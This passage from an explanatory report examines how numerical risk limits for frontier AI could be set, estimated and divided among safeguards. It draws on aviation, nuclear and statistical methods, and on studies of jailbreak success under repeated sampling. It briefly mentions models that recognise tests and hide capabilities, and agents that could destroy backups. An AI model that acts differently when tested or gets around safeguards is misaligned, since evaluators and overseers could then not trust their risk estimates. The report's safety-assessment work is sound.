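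Likelihoods stated in words also cannot be multiplied to give a figure that can be compared with a numerical limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "somewhat likely" means 60 percent and "very unlikely" means 5 percent, there is a 2 percent chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail to prevent the harm, which would break a limit of 1 percent. If "very unlikely" means 0.1 percent instead, the chance is 0.04 percent, well within that limit.

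### An assessment of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, assessed how well developers had defined the risk they would accept. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

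| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median overall | 18% |
| Lowest overall (Cohere) | 8% |
| A company that copied the best practice on every criterion | 54% |
| Median for risk analysis and evaluation | 17% |
| Defining a risk tolerance | below 25% for every company |

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could check.

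The scores depend on criteria that SaferAI had developed itself and that give more credit for a numerical tolerance, so a company that rejects numbers on principle would score lower. But Stelling and colleagues found measurable conditions of any kind lacking, including qualitative ones, so the rejection of numbers doesn't explain the whole result. They assessed companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

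### Why some researchers want a number

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider limits on the risk itself, such as a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. They regard this as more principled than a capability threshold because it directly sets how much risk is too much. Capability is a less direct measure of risk because the same hacking ability could be dangerous in a model anyone can download and much less so in one that only vetted defenders can use.

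Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), whose *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* was the standard used in the assessment, add that a company without a stated limit still sets one implicitly when it decides that its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders cannot see this limit, and the risk can grow with each more capable model. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limit through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until then, they want developers to set and publish their own limits after consulting the public.

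Campos and colleagues link the risk limit, the model's capability and the strength of its safeguards, so that any two determine the third. In their fictional example, a model solves 60 percent of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. The developer then needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year, and has to pause development if it can't reach that level. They also describe the limit as a "budget" that a company can allocate to different capabilities, though dividing it among safeguards is a separate problem.

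Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about using such limits directly, because the risk is hard to estimate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds. The lookup table in ISO 26262 also has a tolerable frequency built in, but its grades correspond roughly to known probabilities. For most capability thresholds, nobody has published a calculation connecting them to a tolerable risk.

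### Where the proposed figures come from

The figures proposed for AI are examples of possible limits. The table lists them beside the limits used in aviation and nuclear power, two industries that researchers often cite as models to follow.

| Limit | Origin |
|---|---|
| At most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | Example from Campos and colleagues |
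| Below a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in damage | Fictional example from Campos and colleagues |
| On the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | A collective limit of 10⁻⁷ divided by an assumed 100 conditions |
| 10⁻⁴ core-damage accidents per reactor-year | A US regulatory benchmark that supports a limit on risk to nearby residents |

Campos and colleagues compare their approach with the aviation figure, which they convert to one catastrophic event in 114,155 years of flying by a single aircraft. They treat the figure as an acceptable frequency of accidents, although the FAA says it is not one.

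The units also make aviation look stricter than it is, because the aviation figure applies to one hour in one aircraft, while the AI figure covers a year of use by everybody who uses the model. If 27,000 jets each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 81 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at 10⁻⁹ per hour would then occur about 0.08 times a year worldwide, which is close to the 10 percent a year in the first row. This does not make 10 percent a suitable limit for AI, because an airliner accident can kill hundreds of people and a biological attack could kill far more.

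The nuclear limit is more useful as a method. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that, for people living near a reactor, the risk of an early death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. A regulator could treat cybercrime similarly. If criminals already caused a hypothetical $100 billion of damage a year, 0.1 percent would allow AI to add $100 million. Engineered pandemics have no comparable record from which to take a percentage.

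Experts have not settled on a figure either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in 2024 and write in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

### Estimating a risk that nobody can test

Researchers cannot test even a lenient limit directly. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the annual chance of a catastrophe is below 1 percent would take 300 years without one. Researchers therefore have to calculate that chance from the probabilities of the smaller steps that lead to a catastrophe, as nuclear engineers do.

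In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why component failure rates do not transfer to a frontier model. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known or modelled failure rates, as engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. An advanced model may also fail in a way that its designers never considered.

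Wisakanto and colleagues start instead from the properties of the AI system, such as its capabilities, specialised knowledge and the tools it can use. Assessors trace how each property could lead to harm in society, and also work backwards from possible harms. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as one per power of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. They then combine the results in a report card.

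Broad bands reflect uncertainty better than a single figure, but they may be too wide to base a decision on. Suppose criminals try a certain attack between 1 and 10 times a year, succeed in 1 to 10 percent of attempts, and cause a catastrophe in 1 to 10 percent of successes. The expected number of catastrophes is then between 0.0001 and 0.1 a year. A limit of 0.01 a year lies inside that range, so the assessment would not show whether the model meets it.

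### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to estimate one such step. In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted fraudulent emails to a large American company, installs malware and steals data or money. The expected damage per year is

N × a × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × D

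where N is the number of groups, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and D is the damage from a successful attack. The three probabilities are for getting in, for creating and installing working malware, and for achieving the group's aims once inside. The study covered only p₂.

Professional forecasters had estimated p₂ at 25 percent without AI. Murray and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts estimated what p₂ would be if that task were the hardest the criminals' model could solve. They worked in two groups and revised their first estimates after discussing them.

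The combined estimates were 30 to 35 percent for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else in the formula changed, a rise from 25 to 40 percent would increase the expected damage by 60 percent. The experts assumed the criminals had full access to the model, so the figures exclude the effect of safeguards against misuse.

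The two groups disagreed sharply. For a task that took the fastest human team 244 minutes, three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55 to 60 percent, while two in the other gave 33 percent. The first group thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought isolated puzzles reveal little about real attacks, which involve many connected problems.

That disagreement could decide whether a company may release a model. Suppose a model may raise p₂ by at most 10 percentage points. The first group's average was 41.5 percent, a rise of 16.5 points, for a much easier task that took the fastest team 42 minutes. The second group estimated a rise of 8 points for the 244-minute task. The first group's estimates would therefore block a model that the second group's would allow, even if it became far more capable.

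Only seven experts gave estimates for every task, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. The experts had just 15 minutes per task. More experts and more time might make the estimates steadier, but extra time alone would not show which group was right about the puzzles. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend experiments that measure how much a model helps people with realistic tasks.

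Later work requires much more detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each quantity at five levels of AI capability. A model of one type of attack may contain tens of quantities, and a model with 30 would require 150 estimates from each expert.

Using numbers exposed the disagreement between the two groups of experts in Murray and colleagues' study, and the assumption behind it. The experts would have disagreed just as much if they had used words, but both groups might have called the added risk "moderate". Critics can still reasonably object that the arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. That danger is greatest if a company publishes the final percentage without the range or the reasons.

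### Harms missing from the list

A calculation of this kind covers only the routes to harm that somebody has listed. In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can often specify and bound the ways a system may fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, consider frontier models fundamentally different because they have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that a model's capabilities depend on how people instruct it and which tools they connect to it. They report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

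Wisakanto and colleagues reply that a systematic search finds more hazards than a short list of familiar ones, and that assessors should leave a generous margin for those it misses. The size of that margin is hard to justify. If the listed routes add up to 0.3 percent a year and the limit is 1 percent, the margin for everything nobody thought of is 0.7 percent, and the calculation cannot show that this is enough.

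An incomplete list of routes is still useful for refusing a release, but it gives much weaker support for approving one. If the combined risk from a few well-supported routes already exceeds the limit, adding the missing routes can only increase the total.

Tests of the model have a similar weakness, because testers who fail to get it to do something dangerous may not have tried the right method. The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Anthropic's report lists hidden capabilities and unnoticed awareness of testing among its limitations. Engineers worry that test conditions for a pedestrian detector differ from the road, but the detector does not recognise a test and change its behaviour.

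### Added risk and its baseline

Many proposals limit marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to existing risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that the baseline is unclear. A company could measure the added risk against a world without AI, the models already on sale, or the model's previous version.

If each new model may raise criminals' chance of making working malware by 5 percentage points over the best model already available, six successive releases could raise that chance from 25 to 55 percent with every company inside its limit. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry over time.

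A fixed baseline without AI would prevent that drift but create a different problem, because once criminals can download a capable model, refusing to release another equally capable one may barely reduce the risk. A single company can fairly consider that when judging what its own refusal would achieve. But a regulator responsible for all the companies needs a limit on total risk, because otherwise companies can use each release to justify the next.

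### Reducing risk without a fixed limit

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, see another problem with multiplying probability by severity. Human extinction would appear infinitely severe, so even a negligible chance of a model causing it would make the product appear infinite. They recommend making risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means a developer would keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

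They also want the evidence to cover the model's whole lifecycle, including the choice of training data. They compare this to aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Testing is only one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe.

Infinite severity is still a problem under ALARP, because no expense is grossly disproportionate if it even slightly reduces the chance of an infinite loss. British regulators also pair the principle with an upper limit on risk. Without one, a developer could release a very dangerous model after showing that nobody could affordably make it safer. A frontier model would need both a fixed target and a duty to reduce risk further, for the same reasons the driverless forklift did.

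Feakins and colleagues compare safety integrity levels with the AI safety levels that developers have set for themselves, and suggest that industry standards could make the AI safety levels more consistent. Each safety integrity level sets a permitted range of failure probabilities for hardware, but a developer's AI safety level prescribes safeguards for a given capability without limiting how often those safeguards may fail.

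### What regulators require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not require a numerical limit on harm. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign must define measurable risk tiers by a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and may add risk estimates to these definitions. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words.

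Developers who sign the EU GPAI Code of Practice must use "state of the art" methods for this work. Jackson and colleagues note in their paper on open problems that the Code does not define the phrase and that experts have not agreed on what it means for risk modelling. A company can therefore comply by using capability thresholds and a verbal rating, much as the leading developers already do. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) clarifies who inside a company must oversee, own, monitor and check the risk, but those people still have to decide how much risk to accept.

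California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" would be especially hard to enforce. With a numerical limit, the dispute would be about the risk estimate, which an outside expert could at least check.

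The next step at the national level in the United States is a set of minimum standards for companies' internal controls. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that the White House had set a 31 January 2027 deadline for the standards. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. As of 5 December, it was not clear whether the standards would include numerical limits. Because they cover internal controls, they will probably deal mainly with procedures, and an auditor can check whether a company followed a procedure without knowing how much risk remains.

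## Whether a frontier risk limit can be divided among safeguards

If a regulator set a numerical limit on the risk from a frontier model, the developer would have to turn that limit into requirements for individual safeguards. These safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, and having staff investigate suspicious accounts. How far the developer can divide the limit among them depends on where people use the model.

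If a company used a frontier model in a warehouse robot to turn spoken instructions into a list of shelves to visit, engineers could treat the model like any other learned component, such as the runway-sign detector. But when the same model is released to the public, it answers millions of people on almost any subject, and engineers lack most of the facts they would need to divide a risk limit among its safeguards.

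### One model, two uses

| What an allocation needs | Model in a warehouse robot | Model on general release |
|---|---|---|
| A defined function | Turn an instruction into a list of shelves | Almost any task a user can describe |
| A known demand rate | The operator counts instructions per hour | The developer can count requests, but not serious attempts to cause harm |
| A stable operational profile | Changes slowly, with the stock and the staff | Changes with the users, their tools and what they learn about the model |
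| Listed failure modes | Wrong shelf, wrong order, no answer | No complete list exists |
| Independent barriers | A laser scanner and brakes that work without the model | Several layers, some of them built from similar models |
| A safe state | The robot stops | The model refuses, but nobody can take back an earlier answer |
| Enough evidence | Trials and delivery records | Few or no catastrophes to count |

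The robot meets these conditions only while its task stays narrow. If the company lets the model order stock as well, engineers have to list new failures and measure new rates. In their paper on open problems in risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues likewise focus on whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone.

For a model on general release, even the first row is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues explain that under safety standards, an organisation starts with the system's intended use and boundaries, and that most AI risk standards were written when systems were narrower. A frontier developer also has to consider uses it never intended. The US standards institute NIST suggests separate profiles for uses such as finance or healthcare. Engineers working from a profile have a defined function again, but users of a general chatbot don't have to keep to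 the uses it covers.

Weak safeguards on a public model may also attract more people who want to misuse it, so the demand rate, here the number of attempts at misuse, may depend on the safeguards whose budget engineers are trying to calculate. The warehouse robot does not have this problem, since staff do not give it more instructions because its brakes are weak.

Failures can also go unnoticed because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a language model can produce a wrong answer that looks right. Even anticipated kinds of failure may therefore be hard to count.

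### A budget for one misuse harm

Engineers can still do the arithmetic for a public model if they are willing to assume the missing figures. Suppose a regulator limits the chance that people use a model to cause one particular kind of harm to 10⁻³ a year. (Like the overall limits that researchers have proposed, this is only an example.) People make 100 serious attempts a year. If the safeguards fail on an attempt, there is a 1 percent chance that the harm follows, because the attacker still has to carry out the rest of the plan. The permitted probability that the safeguards fail is

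10⁻³ ÷ (100 × 0.01) = 10⁻³

or one attempt in 1,000. If the model's training and a separate filter fail independently, each may fail on about 3.2 percent of attempts, because 0.0316 × 0.0316 is about 0.001.

Security analysts already use calculations of this form. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for estimating cyber risk, combines how often attackers act, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Jackson and colleagues warn that simpler models of this type often treat the factors as independent or only weakly related.

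Here, that assumption hides a large error. Suppose 10 percent of the attempts that get past the first layer also get past the second. Both layers then fail on

0.0316 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0032

of attempts, 3.2 times the permitted share. If 10 percent of the failures have a shared cause and the rest can still coincide by chance, as in the earlier calculation for two pedestrian detectors, the result is about four times the permitted share. With the 10 percent overlap, each layer would have to fail on no more than 1 percent of attempts to meet the limit.

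The other inputs are even less certain. If there are 10 to 1,000 attempts a year, and each unblocked attempt has a 0.1 to 10 percent chance of causing harm, the permitted failure probability could be anywhere from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵. A filter that misses one attempt in 100 would be ten times better than necessary if the permitted probability is 10⁻¹, but a thousand times too weak if it is 10⁻⁵.

### Repeated attempts

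An attacker whose first request fails can try again. If the safeguards fail on each try with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1 in 1,000, an attacker who makes 50 tries has about a 4.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows the effect if each of the 100 attackers makes 50 tries and a success still leads to harm 1 percent of the time.

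| Assumptions | Expected harms a year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers, one try each | 0.001 | At the limit |
| 10% overlap, one try each | 0.0032 | 3.2 times |
| Independent layers, 50 tries each | 0.049 | 49 times |
| 10% overlap, 50 tries each | 0.15 | About 150 times |

To meet the limit against 50 tries, the safeguards could fail on at most 1 try in 50,000. Two independent layers would each have to fail about one-seventh as often as before.

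The formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. If the system always gives the same answer to the same request, repeating the request achieves nothing, but a person who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. A developer can also limit the number of tries. Closing an account after five tries lowers the chance of success to about 0.5 percent, if the developer can tell when tries come from the same person.

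In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how repeating a harmful request affects the chance of a harmful response when a model chooses its words partly at random. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and asked for 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, but to 74 percent at least once when it gave 10,000 answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. A test that records one answer per request can therefore make safeguards look much stronger than they are against a persistent user.

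### Estimating outputs too rare to count

By the rule of three, fewer than 100 failure-free trials would support a limit of 3.2 percent for one layer, but about 150,000 would be needed to support a limit of 1 in 50,000 for the whole system. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare outputs with fewer trials.

Importance sampling is the most common. Testers draw from an altered distribution in which the failure is more frequent, then give each failure a weight to correct for the alteration:

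P(failure) = average of w(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here w(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the real probability of case x, and q(x) is its probability in the altered distribution. If 10 percent of the cases drawn from the altered distribution are failures, and each failure is 1,000 times less likely in reality, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴.

Angell and colleagues apply this to a model's answers. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by how likely the original was to produce it. They can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct counting needs. But each estimate is for one exact request, and rewording the request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, even if the person isn't trying to get past the safeguards. The method also requires access to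 the model's internals and an automatic judge to decide which answers are harmful, and the judge can make mistakes.

The altered copy may also fail in different ways from the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz found this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), when they measured how often an 8-billion-parameter model wrote insecure code. On one task, importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low, because the altered copy produced none of the faulty programs that the original occasionally wrote.

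Their own method extrapolates instead. In their main example, the model has to compare two secret codes without letting the time taken reveal anything about them. After extra training for security, it only rarely writes an ordinary comparison, which can leak information. Two thousand runs usually show no failures at all, and as Reichherzer and colleagues put it, "zero is not a rate". They proceed in three steps:

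1. They reverse the effect of the security training, and exaggerate the reversal until the failure becomes common.
2. They choose a level of exaggeration at which the logarithm of the failure rate appears to change steadily, without having to label any answers.
3. They label about 1,000 answers at that level, measure the failure rate and how steeply it is changing, and extrapolate back to the real model.

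In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at the chosen level. Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count, for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁵. Developers could allow for a threefold error by requiring an estimate no higher than a third of the budget. That margin would not always be enough, because one estimate was about eight times too low. The tests also covered only short pieces of code from one model.

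In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift their effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare event. Avoiding the altered copy removes one source of error, but testers still need a way to recognise those answers.

Estimating much smaller probabilities has so far required much simpler models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used models with one, two or four layers. They generated random inputs by fixed rules and estimated how often the model would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next one. They used about 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but each estimation method could run the model only 65,536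 times.

Importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton also tried splitting the model's recorded internal states into two parts and recombining parts from different runs, so that 65,536 states give 4.3 billion combinations. This method could work even if nobody can find an input that causes the failure, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

The ranking of these methods depends on how researchers score errors. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using known true probabilities, which a developer would not have for a new model. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method had less bias overall, but recombination scored better when they penalised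 underestimates heavily. If a developer used these estimates in a failure budget, a false zero could lead it to release a dangerous model, while an overestimate may keep a safe one off the market.

### From a small test to wide use

A developer also needs to know how the risk grows when millions of people send different requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the most dangerous requests in a small test. They measure the probability that each request produces the unwanted behaviour, then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale.

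Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 requests succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁵. The size of the exponent has been multiplied by 5/6, from 6 to 5. The forecasting method assumes that it is multiplied by 5/6 again for every further tenfold increase in requests, falling to about 4.17 at 10,000 and 3.47 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then succeed with a probability of about 3.4×10⁻⁴.

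Jones and colleagues used a test of 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Such forecasts are useful for finding problems before release, but they are too imprecise to show that a model narrowly meets its budget. In their wider tests of the worst request, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

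Estimates based on tests assume that requests in use will come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that attackers won't adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a paper on forecasting the worst losses from AI agents, suggests a partial correction for a change in distribution. If large losses are at most three times as common in use as in the test, developers can prepare the forecast for three times as many uses. This forecast is still not a guaranteed upper limit, and someone has to justify the factor of three.

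These methods estimate the probability of an output, not the probability of harm. To use that estimate in the misuse budget, an engineer would also need the number of serious attempts and the chance that a dangerous answer leads to harm. The estimates are weaker evidence if the model detects that it is being tested.

### An equal share for every component and time step

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a framework that explicitly divides a permitted failure probability. The framework monitors a deployed AI, estimates the risk from its data, hardware and model, and restricts whichever component seems responsible when the risk rises. Each component has its own limit. The operator also chooses δ, the permitted probability that any component exceeds its limit at any of the next T time steps.

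In the simplest version, every component gets an equal share at every step:

δ ÷ (3T)

There are 3T shares, so they add up to δ. This sum is an upper bound on the total risk even if the components fail together, as it is at an "or" gate in a fault tree. CENTRY therefore does not need the two-layer misuse budget's assumption of independence.

The shares soon become very small. If δ is 1 percent and the system checks once a day for a year, each share is

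0.01 ÷ (3 × 365) ≈ 9×10⁻⁶

CENTRY's estimate of the probability that a component exceeds its limit, plus the largest amount by which that estimate could be too low, must not exceed this share. The estimates must therefore be accurate to within 9 in a million. By the rule of three, checking a rate this low for one component would take about 330,000 daily observations without a violation, or about 900 years. The operator would also have to know when a violation occurred, but CENTRY can only infer the component risks from the system's behaviour.

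Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that calibrated probabilities and workable interventions are "not automatic in real deployments" and that operators must establish them for each system. The guarantee for total risk also requires a limit on how much risk the components add by interacting. For example, an unreliable data source might do little harm until the model can act on what it finds there.

In Banerjee and Raju's worked example, an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines confidently answers, without citing a source, that a combination of two drugs needs no special review. CENTRY had estimated that answers of this kind would occur only 4 percent of the time. CENTRY attributes the problem mainly to the data, blocks an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. Banerjee and Raju made up the figures for illustration,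 so the example explains the procedure but does not show that CENTRY would identify the right cause in practice.

Data, hardware and the model are not safeguards, so a developer who wanted to divide a limit between a filter and account monitoring would have to add both as components. The developer would then need a calibrated estimate for each.

### Where a partial budget would help

Accidents are easier to budget than deliberate misuse. Suppose an AI agent makes a million database changes a year for a company's customers, and the company will tolerate ten permanent losses of data. Its backups restore deleted data in 99 cases out of 100. The agent may then wrongly delete data in at most

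10 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.01) = 10⁻³

of its changes, or one in 1,000. Testers could support that figure with 3,000 failure-free changes on copies of real databases. In service, an agent at its limit would make about 19 wrong deletions a week, so the company would probably notice within a week or two if an update doubled the rate.

This budget works because the failures are frequent and easy to recognise, and nobody is trying to cause them. The company can also measure how well its backups work, though it has to keep them out of the agent's reach. If 1 percent of wrong deletions also destroyed the backup, the expected losses would double to about 20 a year.

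For such accidents, the expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula as a first approximation, and notes that it does not model adaptive or adversarial behaviour. The result depends on what counts as a failure. The paper compares three definitions: the first counts only harmful answers, the second adds other cases where the model should have refused, and the third also adds meaningless text. Developers have to choose a definition before the test, because otherwise they could meet the budget by changing the definition.

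*READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for approving AI agents in business, applies the same discipline to the size of losses. Before looking at the test results, a company sets the average loss it will tolerate in the worst cases, for example the worst 5 percent. The agent qualifies for a given task only if a cautious upper estimate of that loss is within the tolerance. If there are too few severe cases to support an estimate, the result is "insufficient evidence", and the company may not relax the tolerance. This rule is important because the procedure calculates the upper estimate by resampling the test cases, so if the test contained no catastrophic loss, none of the resampled sets will contain one either.

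A company could combine budgets like these with other rules for harms it cannot count. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, subtracts the expected cost of ordinary failures from a system's benefits and sets separate budgets for harms nobody can price. Both the net benefit and the budgets depend on the deployment, so a model may be acceptable for one job but not another.

The best argument for partial budgets is that developers could start using them now. If developers waited for a credible limit on catastrophic misuse, they would have no limit on insecure code or lost data, which they can already measure. A budget for a single misuse safeguard could also be useful before anyone trusts the total risk limit. If a filter may miss at most 3.2 percent of a fixed set of test attempts and misses 6 percent after an update, the developer has a clear reason to stop the update,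 even if it cannot calculate the change in annual risk.

A company could wrongly present a good accident record as evidence that its model is safe in general. An agent could stay within its data-loss budget for years while the same model became much more useful to an attacker. The company should therefore list, next to each budget, the serious harms that the budget does not cover, and say what evidence it would need before releasing a more capable model. For the misuse harm above, the permitted failure probability could lie anywhere between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁵, so the rule in *READY or Not* would give a result of "insufficient evidence".
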